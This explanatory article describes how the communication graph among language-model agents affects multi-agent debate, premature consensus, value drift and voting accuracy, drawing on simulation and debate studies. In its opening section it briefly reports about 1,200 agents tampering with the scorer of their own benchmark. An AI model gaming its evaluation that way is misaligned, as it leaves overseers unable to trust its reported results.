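# How the connections among language-model agents affect premature consensus and the spread of one agent's values

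## Agent groups, their connections and premature consensus

A language-model agent is a running instance of a language model that receives messages and produces answers or actions. Developers often run agents in groups that work on one question or divide a larger task, with the text from one agent going into the input of others. The group's communication topology specifies which agents receive text from which others. It affects how much text the agents process, how soon they settle on one answer, and what happens to an answer that only one or two of them hold.

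These groups can now be very large. In September 2026, about 10,000 concurrent agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid motion, some 88 hours after the effort began. The agents sent 2.7 million messages along the way, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) mentions about 1,200 agents at OpenAI that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026 while tampering with the scorer of their own benchmark. It also mentions Moltbook, a social platform for agents only, with hundreds of thousands of members. Most experiments on how agents debate use only three to six agents.

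### Reading and debating

Agent A reads agent B when the software that runs the group pastes B's last answer, usually with B's reasoning, into A's next prompt. A then produces a new answer. Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) draw this as an arrow from B to A in *ValueFlow*. A can read B without B ever reading A. In one round, every active agent reads its peers' last messages and answers again.

In multi-agent debate, each agent first answers the question alone. It then reads its peers' answers and revises its own, for one or more rounds. If the agents still disagree at the end, a majority vote decides the group's answer.

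The procedure goes back to *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), which mostly used three copies of the model behind ChatGPT and two rounds. The revision prompt listed the other agents' solutions and asked for an updated response. One example asks for the total number of gems in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent used muddled algebra and guessed 225. The other worked out 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a correct total of 595. After reading both solutions, the first agent recomputed and got 560, which was closer but still wrong. One round later, both agents gave 595.

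With 2023 models, debate raised accuracy on arithmetic problems to 81.8%, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote among agents that never read each other's answers. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, tested three small open-weight models and found that debate gained about one percentage point over the initial vote in two of them, with no clear gain in the third. Du and colleagues also noticed that their agents almost always ended on a single answer, although nothing in the procedure guarantees agreement, a pattern that later work has emphasized. They called the agents "agreeable" and suspected that training on human feedback was the reason. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

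### Six agents in five layouts

A few terms from graph theory describe who reads whom. An agent's degree is the number of peers to which it has a connection. A hub is an agent with far more connections than most others. The path length between two agents is the number of connections on the shortest route from one to the other. Density is the number of connections present divided by the number possible. Li, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, write it as

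D = 2E / (n(n − 1)),

where n is the number of agents and E the number of two-way connections. Each of the n agents could connect to n − 1 others. Multiplying the two counts every pair twice, so the number of possible connections is n(n − 1)/2, and D is E divided by that.

Six agents can be connected in several ways. In a complete graph, each agent reads the other five. In a ring, each agent reads its two neighbours. In a star, one hub reads the other five agents, and they read only the hub. A chain is a ring with one connection removed. In a two-layer layout, three agents answer first, and the other three each read all of those answers. The first three don't read the second three's answers.

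| Layout | Connections | Density | Degree | Longest path | Peer messages read per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 15 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 30 |
| Ring | 6 | 0.4 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Star | 5 | 0.33 | 5 for the hub, 1 for the rest | 2 | 10 |
| Chain | 5 | 0.33 | 1 at the ends, 2 elsewhere | 5 | 10 |
| Two layers of three | 9, one-way | 0.3 | 3 | 1, forward only | 9 |

The last row needs a different count because its connections run one way. Six agents allow 30 one-way connections, two for each pair, and the layers use nine of them, which gives a density of 0.3. If the same nine connections ran both ways, the formula above would give 0.6, so a density is ambiguous unless it is clear which kind of connection was counted.

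Density also leaves out how far answers must travel and which agents they pass through. The star and the chain have the same density and require the same amount of reading, but in the star any agent's answer can reach any other agent within two rounds, always through the hub. In the chain an answer needs five rounds to get from one end to the other, through four agents that may each rewrite or drop it. The ring falls between the two. Agents on opposite sides are three steps apart, so a debate with one revision round ends before either receives any trace of the other's answer.

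Real systems are less tidy but fall into similar families. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into layered, centralized, decentralized and shared-message-pool layouts. A centralized system resembles the star. A pool that every agent reads in full amounts to a complete graph, even if it isn't drawn as one.

The number of messages agents read depends on how many other agents each one is connected to. In a complete graph of six agents, each agent reads five messages per round, for a total of 30. In a ring, each reads two, for a total of 12. The agents write six messages per round in both cases, but each message goes into more prompts in the complete graph. For n agents, the complete graph requires n(n − 1) readings per round and the ring requires 2n. With 12 agents the totals are 132 and 24, and with 100 agents they are 9,900 and 200. With 10,000 agents,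 a complete graph would put 9,999 messages into every prompt, or about 100 million readings per round, compared with 20,000 for a ring. OpenAI divided its agents into groups that communicated only internally, and later passed useful insights from one group to another.

Removing connections between agents cuts costs by a smaller percentage than it cuts messages, because every prompt also contains the question and the instructions, and the first round has no peer messages to cut. When Li and colleagues switched six agents from the complete graph to the ring on a set of mathematics problems, peer messages fell by 60% and input text by 41.5%, while accuracy stayed about the same or improved.

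### Agreement that comes too early

Premature consensus occurs when a group agrees before using the information or alternatives its members had, and so loses a better answer. The treasure chest example can show how this happens. The following invented run has six agents, A to F, in a complete graph.

A and B give the correct answer, 595. C, D and E assume there are twice as many emeralds as diamonds, instead of twice as many as rubies, and get 175 + 140 + 350 = 665. F makes a multiplication error and gets 560. Each agent then reads the other five answers. F sees three votes for 665 and two for 595, and changes to 665. B sees three for 665, one for 595 and one for 560, and also changes to 665. A sees the same split as B but stays at 595. C, D and E keep their answer, so five agents now answer 665. In the next round, A reads five messages that all give 665 and changes, so all six agents agree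 on a wrong answer.

The agents had read 60 peer messages by then. In the first revision round, every agent's prompt included at least one peer message with the correct working, and no agent ever found a fault in that working. A vote before any discussion would also have returned 665, by three to two to one, so the discussion did not change the group's answer. It did remove the disagreement, which might have prompted somebody to check.

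Similar runs are common in debates that researchers have measured. Batra and colleagues found that when groups of three began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, they settled on the majority's initial answer in 73–83% of cases, whether it was right or wrong. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), a controlled study using logic puzzles, found that agents that began in a correct majority ended correct more than 97% of the time with every model, while agents facing an incorrect majority recovered much less reliably.

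The written reasons may not reveal much about why an agent like B changes its answer. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that had just read their peers' messages and forced them to answer before they could write any reasoning. Among Qwen3.5-9B agents that went on to change their answer, the forced answer already matched the eventual one 65.4% of the time, so many had switched before writing an argument for the new answer. The figure was 22.3% for agents that reconsidered alone, without peer messages.

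A unanimous vote after debate is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Batra and colleagues measure this by calculating how many independent voters a group of agents is equivalent to. For three agents, the number is 3/(1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between agents' being right or wrong on the same question. This gives three voters when ρ is 0 and one when ρ is 1. After twelve rounds of debate on initially disputed questions, three agents were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for three agents that had reconsidered alone for just as long.

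A group can also miss an answer that its members could reach only by combining what they know. In what psychologists call a hidden profile, everyone knows some of the facts, each member holds others privately, and only the combined facts point to the best choice. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) counts a task as a hidden profile if, before discussion, an agent with all the facts is right at least 80% of the time and agents with only their own share are right no more than 20% of the time. *Consilience* (2026) summarizes results from HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks on which Li, Naito and Shirado tested 15 models. Groups that jointly held enough information still converged on wrong answers, and larger or generally stronger models were not reliably better at pooling information.

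Most agreement among agents is not premature consensus. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three different models debate 4,158 ten-option exam questions over four rounds. The agents ended unanimous and right on 3,434 questions, and unanimous and wrong on 586. Without an answer key, the two outcomes look alike. Of the 1,963 questions on which the agents disagreed at first, 469, or 23.9%, ended in unanimous error. On the other 117 questions that ended in unanimous error, the agents had agreed on the wrong answer from the start, so there was no right answer for them to abandon. The 23.9% is best taken as an upper limit on premature consensus among the disputed questions, since it includes any on which all the opening answers were wrong.

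*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) measures the loss of correct answers more directly. On hard arithmetic with the model Ministral-3-8B, at least one agent independently produced the right answer in 53.0% of cases, but the team's final accuracy was 20.7%. Discussion doesn't account for all of that gap, because a lone correct agent would also lose a plain majority vote.

How quickly agents agree is a poor guide to whether their consensus is premature, which depends on what information the group had not yet used. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, a rule that stopped the debate at the first unanimous answer ended it sooner on mathematics (round 1.43 on average) than on law (round 1.81). When the rule stopped a debate before the last round, the answer was right 94.9% of the time in mathematics and 67.9% in law. If six agents all get an easy sum right, they agree at once and lose nothing.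 *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) also lists slow drift towards a wrong answer as a separate failure from quick agreement on one.

Debate can also cause a different problem, failure to agree. In *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), one round of standard debate raised the share of questions with no majority answer from 0.4% to 15.2% on one dataset and from 5.6% to 14.2% on another. A designer who only tries to prevent early agreement may see more of these failures, but the system can at least detect them and pass the question to a person.

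### Value deviation

Anyone can show that the answer 665 is wrong by redoing the multiplication. But one agent in a group might also begin to put far more weight on preserving a good public image than the others do, and no calculation can settle how much weight is right. This is an example of a value deviation, which is a difference between the values one agent expresses and those intended for, or held by, the rest of the group.

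To measure an agent's values in *ValueFlow*, Liu and colleagues took 56 values from the Schwartz Value Survey, a standard psychology questionnaire, and wrote ten yes-or-no questions for each. A second language model rates how strongly each response endorses the value, from 0 to 10, and the average is the agent's score for that value. If an agent scores 5 on preserving public image by itself and 8 after reading responses from altered peers, it has moved by three points. The 5 is a baseline, not a correct answer.

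The choice of baseline affects whether a shift is detected. If all six agents drift together from 5 to 8, comparing each with the rest of the group shows no deviation, and only a comparison with the intended value reveals the shift.

Debate researchers have had to adjust their measures in the same way. For questions of opinion, *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports only how often initially divided agents end up unanimous. For questions with an answer key, it also reports whether the agents were right. Batra and colleagues assembled 2,400 questions, 700 of which have no reference answer. On those 700, they count a changed answer as influence, not as a correction or a mistake. Task scores do not reliably show changes in values, because a group's values can shift, and the shift can spread from agent to agent, while the group's accuracy on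 questions of fact stays the same.

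## Why fewer connections can keep a group exploring longer, and when they do not

In the treasure chest run, the correct answer, 595, disappeared because the two agents that had it each read five peers and switched to the majority answer. With fewer peers to read, one of them might have kept 595 for longer. Philosophers of science and organization theorists studied this possibility well before language models could debate, mostly with simulated agents. They found that cutting connections can help a group reach the truth, and later work has mostly examined how often cutting them doesn't help.

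### A model of scientists who share results

Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) applies a model from the economists Bala and Goyal to science. In its medical example, every researcher knows the success rate of an old treatment, but nobody knows whether a new treatment is better or worse. Each agent has a credence, which is the probability it assigns to the new treatment being better.

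1. Each agent starts with a random credence.
2. An agent with a credence above 0.5 tries the new treatment on a batch of patients and counts the successes. An agent at 0.5 or below uses the old treatment, which yields no new information.
3. Each agent reads its neighbours' results along with its own.
4. Each agent updates its credence by Bayes' rule, and the group returns to step 2.

A run can end with every agent almost certain that the new treatment is better, or with every agent back on the old one. The second ending is permanent because nobody is testing the new treatment any more, so no new results can change anyone's credence. In Zollman's simulations the new treatment really was better, so returning to the old one was always a mistake.

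Suppose the new option succeeds with probability 0.5 + ε if it is better and 0.5 − ε if it is worse. An agent with credence c reads about n tests of it, its own included, of which k succeeded. Michalski, Serwata and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Network Epistemology*, write its new credence as

c′ = (0.5 + ε)^(2k − n) · c / [(0.5 + ε)^(2k − n) · c + (0.5 − ε)^(2k − n) · (1 − c)].

The same rule is easier to use with odds, c/(1 − c). Each update multiplies the odds by (0.5 + ε)/(0.5 − ε) raised to the power 2k − n, the number of successes minus the number of failures.

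### One round with six agents

Suppose six agents, A to F, are testing a new option that succeeds either 60% or 40% of the time. The true rate is 60%. All six start with credence 0.6 (odds of 1.5) that the rate is 60%, and each tests the option ten times. A is unlucky and sees three successes and seven failures. The other five each see five successes and five failures.

An even split leaves the odds unchanged, because successes minus failures is zero. A's result has four more failures than successes, so it multiplies the odds by 1.5⁻⁴, lowering them from 1.5 to about 0.30. That is a credence of 0.23, and an agent at 0.23 stops testing.

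In a complete graph, all six agents read A's result, fall to 0.23 and stop. The group has lost the better option for good after one round. In a ring, only A and its neighbours B and F read the bad result. C, D and E stay at 0.6 and go on testing. If every later batch comes out exactly as a 60% success rate would predict, with six successes in ten, the ring recovers:

| Credence after round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
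|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| B and F | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| C and E | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.97 | above 0.99 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Any agent in a complete graph | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

B and F start testing again in the fourth round, and A in the fifth.

The example favors the ring because the other five agents also had slightly poor results. If they had each seen the expected six successes, all six agents in the complete graph would have pooled their results and reached 0.94 after one round, while in the ring three agents would have reached 0.94 and three would still have been at 0.60. When agents share results widely, the other results usually outweigh one bad batch. In this example, agents in the complete graph give up after the first round only if the 60 tests produce 29 successes or fewer, which happens between 4% and 5% of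 the time.

Zollman ran each graph 10,000 times. The ring found the better option more often than the wheel, which is a ring plus one agent that everyone reads, and the wheel did so more often than the complete graph. He then tried every graph of three to six agents. Among the six-agent graphs, density predicted success better than any other common measure, and lower density was better. It made no difference whether some agents had many more connections than others, so the wheel's hub seems to do harm by adding connections rather than by being central.

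The sparse graphs were more reliable but slower. With six agents, success rates were all between 80% and 90%, but the average time to success ranged from a few hundred rounds to well over a thousand. Four of the five most reliable graphs had so few connections that removing any one would have split the group in two. The five fastest graphs had every possible connection or were missing at most three.

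### How hard the problem has to be

In Zollman's simulations, the new option succeeded 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%, and each agent ran 1,000 tests per round. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports simulations of the same model with different settings, each run at least 10,000 times. With ten agents and a 51% success rate for the new option, the ring's advantage over the complete graph was under two percentage points, and at 52.5% it disappeared. The advantage grew when agents ran fewer tests per round and shrank in larger groups.

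These numbers are easier to compare as changes in an agent's odds. A typical batch in Zollman's setting has 501 successes and 499 failures, which changes the odds by less than 1%. When the success rate is 51%, a typical batch of 1,000 multiplies the odds by about 2.2. Ten tests of the 60% option in the six-agent example multiply them by almost the same amount. The example shows how the mechanism works, but its evidence is about as strong as in a setting where Rosenstock and colleagues found almost no benefit from the ring.

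The extra time a ring needs also rises steeply with group size. For 100 agents at Zollman's 50.1%, the ring converged on the better option in 100% of runs and the complete graph in 99.12%, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete graph.

Rosenstock and colleagues showed that Zollman's effect needs a small group, little data per round and two options that are hard to tell apart. They didn't refute him, since they never saw the complete graph beat the ring on accuracy. They also pointed out that it is odd to advise a group to share less information exactly when information is scarce. They preferred to have agents keep investigating both options, or to require more data before anyone settles, and both remedies let every agent read everything.

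The model describes agents that collect fresh evidence and share the raw results. It therefore fits agents that run experiments or test code much better than agents that debate a fixed exam question, even if three to six language-model agents on a hard question may seem to be in the right range. In such a debate, no new data arrive and each agent reads its peers' conclusions. When an agent changes its answer, the group loses a supporter of the old answer but does not lose a source of test results.

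Some variants of the model come closer to debate. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018), agents still share data but also gain from acting as their neighbours do. An agent adds k(a − b) to the value of an option, where a is the number of neighbours who chose that option in the last round, b is the number who chose the other, and k is the strength of the wish to conform. This generally made accurate consensus less likely. Weatherall and O'Connor also discuss a model by Mohseni and Williams in which agents share only their stated opinions. In that model, rings did particularly well in the short run because agents with few connections were more likely to state what their own evidence indicated. Language-model agents often adopt the majority view before writing any argument for it, so this effect is probably a better reason to cut their connections than Zollman's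 original one.

### Other ways to keep alternatives alive

In 2010, Zollman published a second version of the model, in which agents can assign the new option any success rate, not just one of two. He called the property that mattered most transient diversity, which is disagreement that lasts long enough for each option to get a fair test and then ends. Sparse connections produce it, and so do strong initial beliefs that a few bad results can't shift. Combining the two made disagreement last too long, with agents often still disagreeing after 10,000 rounds. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, a review of this literature, adds that noise in communication can also keep a group's solutions varied for a while.

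Disagreement can also become permanent for reasons unrelated to the graph. In *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017), agents give less weight to evidence from peers whose credences are far from their own. These agents can split into camps that never agree, even though everyone shares honest data, and this typically makes their beliefs less accurate.

Which graph does better can depend on how much agents explore on their own. Kummerfeld and Zollman simulated eight agents that usually took the option with the best record so far but sometimes tried the other one at random. When Rosenstock and colleagues reran that model, the ring did better when agents explored 5% of the time, and the complete graph did better when they explored 35% of the time. Both differences shrank as the better option became easier to recognize.

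Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024), in *Group problem solving*, studied groups that face a deadline. Groups of 3 to 96 agents chose between options that succeed 50% and 49% of the time. After 2,000 rounds, the sparsest graphs were best only in groups of eight or fewer. From 12 agents upwards, accuracy peaked at a density of about 0.35, because in sparser groups the better option hadn't yet spread to everyone. With 10,000 rounds, the peak fell to about 0.2. A group of language-model agents that stops after three or four rounds has a much tighter deadline than either.

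Groups with similar average accuracy can differ greatly in how often most of their agents are wrong. With 48 agents, Jonard and colleagues found that about 80% of agents ended up right both at the lowest possible connection density, 0.04, and at a density near 0.78. At the low density, most of the group was right in almost every run, whereas at the high density the whole group was right in about three runs out of four and wrong in the rest. A majority vote at the end would therefore give the right answer nearly every time in the sparse group, but it would not correct the dense group's failures.

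They also divided 96 agents into tightly connected clusters and linked the clusters by redirecting some connections at random. Clusters of 12 to 24 agents did best, with about a tenth of the connections redirected.

Another approach keeps the diversity inside each agent. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) gives every agent two rival theories of combustion and a weight for each. Sixteen such agents on a complete graph first saw evidence that burning objects lose mass, which favours the phlogiston theory, and later evidence that they gain mass. After a delay and a period of uncertainty, the group switched to the oxygen theory. Full connection didn't keep these agents on the phlogiston theory, but their situation was easier than in Zollman's model. They received observations in every round whichever theory they favoured, so giving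 up on a theory did not stop the evidence.

None of these remedies deals with an agent that isn't trying to find the truth. Holman and Bruner added biased agents, which only try to sway the others, to a model like Zollman's. Rosenstock and colleagues report that the more connected groups did better in these simulations.

### Searching a landscape of solutions

Much research and engineering involves searching among many possible solutions rather than choosing between two. Small changes to a decent solution often make it worse, even when a far better one exists elsewhere. Modellers describe this as a rugged landscape, in which height represents a solution's quality. A group fails when all its members gather on a minor peak, where every nearby step leads down.

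In 2007 Lazer and Friedman simulated agents on such a landscape. Each agent copied the best solution among its contacts if that was better than its own, and otherwise made a small change to its own. They compared a group in which every agent could see every other with one in which each agent saw only its nearest neighbours on a lattice, as Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) describe in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*. The fully connected group was ahead at first, but the lattice group found better solutions in the long run.

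Mason and Watts tried a similar task with people in 2012 and got the opposite result. They connected groups of 16 in eight different graphs, and each participant could see the choices and payoffs of three others while searching a two-dimensional map of hidden payoffs for 15 rounds. Groups did better on graphs with a short average path length, where news of a good find reaches everyone in fewer steps.

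The two results conflict less than they seem to. Lazer and Friedman changed how many contacts each agent had. Mason and Watts gave everyone three contacts in every graph, which kept density at 0.2, and varied only the arrangement. Their experiment is therefore evidence that short paths help, but it didn't test the effect of adding connections. They also scored groups on the payoffs earned over the whole game, so finding a good spot early raised the score, while Lazer and Friedman's conclusion was about the long run.

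Whether slow or fast graphs do better also depends on how agents copy. Barkoczi and Galesic put 100 simulated agents on ten graphs, including the eight from the human experiment, for 200 steps. Agents sampled either three or nine contacts. Under a "best member" rule, an agent considered the highest-scoring solution in its sample. Under a "conformity" rule, it considered the most common one. The slow graphs did better with best-member copying, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, but the fast graphs did better with conformity. Mason and Watts's participants were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of their neighbours shared, which looks more like conformity.

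On complex landscapes, conformity with three contacts eventually outperformed every other rule. This is surprising because majorities pulled agents away from correct answers in the debates. The results probably differ because Barkoczi and Galesic's agents adopted a popular solution only after checking that its payoff was higher than their own. Language-model agents can make this check when they are writing code that has tests, but on a question of law or ethics there is often nothing to check an answer against.

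People sometimes do better on slow graphs. In the data science contests of *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, groups with slow graphs won every trial on both their best solution and their members' average solution quality. Participants adopted only solutions that were better than their own. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) offers another explanation for the contradictory results, which is that the better graph depends on how neighbours use each other's work. In its simulations, groups with slow graphs did better when neighbours copied each other's finished solutions, while well-connected groups did better when neighbours worked on a solution together.

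Bernstein, Shore and Lazer changed the timing of communication instead of the graph. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) reports their finding that intermittent communication can outperform constant communication because breaks restore independent exploration. A designer can apply this to any graph, including a complete one, by having language-model agents work separately between exchanges.

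### Sixteen language-model agents on eight graphs

He et al. repeated the Mason–Watts experiment with language-model agents. Sixteen copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, searched a 101-by-101 grid for 15 rounds. Each cell had a hidden payoff from 0 to 100, and only one peak reached 100. In every round, each agent received its own and its three neighbours' past choices and payoffs, then picked a cell. Each agent was instructed to maximise its own total payoff.

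The eight graphs were the same ones Mason and Watts used, with average path lengths from 2.20 to 3.87. The 60 landscapes had three levels of difficulty. About 20% of cells were worth 80 or more on the easiest landscapes, compared with about 5% on the hardest, which had eight lesser peaks where a group could get stuck. Every group played every landscape on every graph, for 480 games per type of agent.

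One version of the language-model agents received only the rules of the game. The other also received a sentence in the first round telling it to choose its first cell uniformly at random. He and colleagues also ran two statistical search programs on the same landscapes. The programs fit a smooth surface to the known payoffs and use a fixed formula to weigh promising cells against unexplored ones. For comparison with people, the researchers reanalysed 232 games from the original experiment.

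| Searchers | Change in average payoff per extra step of path length | p-value, by game | p-value, by graph | Choices close to a neighbour's last choice | Correlation between copying and payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, rules only | −0.41 | 0.619 | 0.260 | 77% | 0.25 |
| Language model, random first choice | −1.37 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 86% | 0.42 |
| Search program, upper confidence bound | −0.99 | 0.026 | below 0.001 | 74% | 0.87–0.90 |
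| Search program, expected improvement | −1.26 | 0.005 | below 0.001 | 75% | 0.87–0.90 |
| People, original experiment | −4.65 | 0.010 | 0.082 | 54% | 0.69 |

A negative number in the second column means that longer paths lowered the payoff. The p-value is the probability of a slope at least that steep if path length made no difference. The "by graph" column uses the average of the games played on each graph, because there were only eight different path lengths. By that stricter standard, the original human result is only suggestive. The size of the human slope can't be compared with the others because people searched different landscapes.

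When their first choices were random, the language-model agents did better on graphs with shorter paths, as people had. When their first choices were not random, the graph made no detectable difference. Longer paths did not help on the harder landscapes in either case, although Lazer and Friedman's simulation suggests they would.

The two versions seem to differ because of the agents' first choices. Agents that received only the rules chose the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 first choices. The sixteen agents in a group had therefore all seen the same cell, so they had nothing new to learn from one another, whichever graph connected them. With random first choices, each agent could immediately learn three new payoffs from its neighbours. Debates among copies of one model have a similar problem when every copy starts with the same wrong answer.

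The added sentence raised the average payoff by 9.44 points over the whole game. Shortening the average path from the longest to the shortest added about 2.3 points for agents with random first choices, and less than 3 points for any of the search programs. The sentence also helped more groups find the top of the landscape. By the last round, between 62% and 76% of groups with the sentence had found a payoff of at least 99, depending on difficulty, compared with 25% to 54% of groups without it and 91% to 99% of groups of search programs. He and colleagues do not conclude that prompts matter more than graphs in general, which would require an experiment that varied many prompts and many graphs together.

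Differences in copying may explain why the language-model agents did worse than the programs. The agents imitated their neighbours at least as often as the programs did, but among agents that received only the rules, those that copied more earned only slightly more. In the programs, copying and payoff were closely correlated. He and colleagues interpret this as the agents copying their neighbours' positions with too little regard to how well those neighbours were doing.

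The agents also converged fast. With random first choices, they began 42 to 54 cells apart on average and ended two or three cells apart, while people went from 43 to 10. Once all the agents are in one small area, they can learn little from their neighbours, which probably explains why path length had no detectable effect on final-round payoffs for any of the artificial searchers. The whole benefit of short paths came from the early rounds, so it would have mattered less in a longer game.

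These results come from one model, one prompt template and one kind of task. In particular, the tendency to start at the centre may not carry over to other models. Every agent on every graph had three neighbours, so the experiment does not show how the same agents would do with two or fifteen.

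## Deciding whether the agents should talk at all

The layout that uses the least compute has no connections among the agents. Each agent answers alone, and the software that runs the group returns the most common answer. Prompts don't have to include other agents' messages, and no agent can copy another's mistake. Every other layout uses more compute, so it is worth using only if it gives better results.

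### What an independent vote is worth

Suppose five agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 0.7, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are right, which has probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

If five agents are each right 70% of the time and make errors independently, their majority vote is right about 84% of the time, and nine such agents would reach 90%. If the five agents instead speak in turn and everyone copies the first speaker, the group is unanimous every time but right only 70% of the time.

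Real agents gain less from voting because they tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose each agent is right with probability 0.9 on 60% of the questions and 0.4 on the rest. Its average accuracy is still 0.7, but a majority vote of five is right only 72% of the time. Adding more agents eventually lowers the vote's accuracy. With hundreds of agents, the vote gets nearly every easy question right and nearly every hard one wrong, so its accuracy falls towards 60%. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the general rule for repeated samples from one model, which is that the vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right as the number of samples increases.

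Mixing models helps less than expected because they share much of their training data and methods. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation ρ between two models' errors was 0.391. For k models, the earlier formula for equivalent independent voters becomes k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), so the nine models were worth 2.18 votes and five were worth about two. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise the total above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. The panel agreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and roughly 94% predicted for independent voters.

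Correlated errors may become a bigger problem as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A designer therefore needs to compare connected agents with both an unconnected vote and the best single agent.

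### Why debate can leave the average belief unchanged

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, debate doesn't make agents more likely to be right on average. In their model, an agent holds a weight for each possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight, which is also the probability that the agent gives that answer. In each round, the agent reads its own and its neighbours' answers and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears.

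Suppose five identical agents in a complete graph each put weight 7 on the right answer and 3 on the wrong one, so each has a belief of 0.7 in the right answer. If all five answer correctly, everyone's belief rises to 12/15, or 0.8. If only two do, it falls to 9/15, or 0.6. On average 3.5 of the five answers are right, so the expected new belief is 10.5/15, which is still 0.7.

The same thing happens with any weights. Let p be an agent's belief in the right answer, A its total weight and m the number of answers it reads. If its neighbours' average belief is also p, it expects to read mp right answers, and its expected new belief is

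(pA + mp) / (A + m) = p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Individual debates still move towards or away from the truth, but these movements cancel out on average.

The theorem is about each agent's belief, not the group's vote. In the five-agent example, the vote's accuracy falls slightly, from 83.7% before the debate to 82.6% after one round, because the agents all share the same raised or lowered belief and are more likely to be wrong together.

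Identical agents in a complete graph meet the condition that an agent's belief equals the average belief of its neighbours, but agents in a ring may not. Choi and colleagues give an example with four agents in which only one answers correctly at first. After one round, the agent opposite that one has a belief of 0.2 in the correct answer and the other three have 0.4, so the lagging agent's belief should tend to rise. The average belief of the whole group still has no tendency to rise, because every agent in a ring has the same number of readers.

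### How well the theory fits

Choi and colleagues tested five copies of a model on seven sets of questions, ranging from arithmetic to choosing the more helpful and harmless of two texts. These are average accuracies for two small models from 2024:

| Model | One agent | Vote without debate | Complete graph, two rounds | Complete graph, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
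| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Qwen's average was lower with debate than with voting because of arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the two-round debate 76%. On the other six sets, the vote averaged 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. For Llama, the vote had the higher average even without arithmetic.

Some of the early enthusiasm for debate may have come from faulty scoring. Debate beat voting on school mathematics by 75.3% to 67.0% with the method Du and colleagues had used to extract answers from the agents' text. When Choi and colleagues required a fixed answer format, voting scored higher, at 94.0% to 88.7%.

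Individual agents' accuracy mostly stayed flat from round to round, as the theory predicts. One exception was the Qwen agents, whose accuracy on formal logic fell from 49% to 40% over five rounds. Newer models can also do better than the theory predicts. *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found no upward drift in Qwen2.5-3B but a persistent gain over the vote in the later Qwen3-4B.

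They also tested the assumption that agents only count answers. They gave an agent either correct or incorrect reasoning from a peer, matched in length and with every stated answer removed. In all four combinations of model and question set, the agent leaned more towards the right answer after correct reasoning than after incorrect reasoning. Such agents do more than count answers, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that the theorem also does not apply to creative work, which has no fixed list of answers to count.

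### Tilting the debate towards right answers

Debate can improve on the neutral result only if right answers have more influence than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues first used the answer key to stop any agent that gave a correct answer from changing it, which raised Qwen's average after five rounds from about 71% to 83%. A version that doesn't need the answer key lets an agent keep its answer whenever it matches the previous round's majority. This raised the two-round average from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below the vote without debate.

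In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers and started the debate with five of them, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. They also trained the agents to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 and to take their peers' confidence into account. If confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones, weighting answers by confidence raises the expected belief in the right answer.

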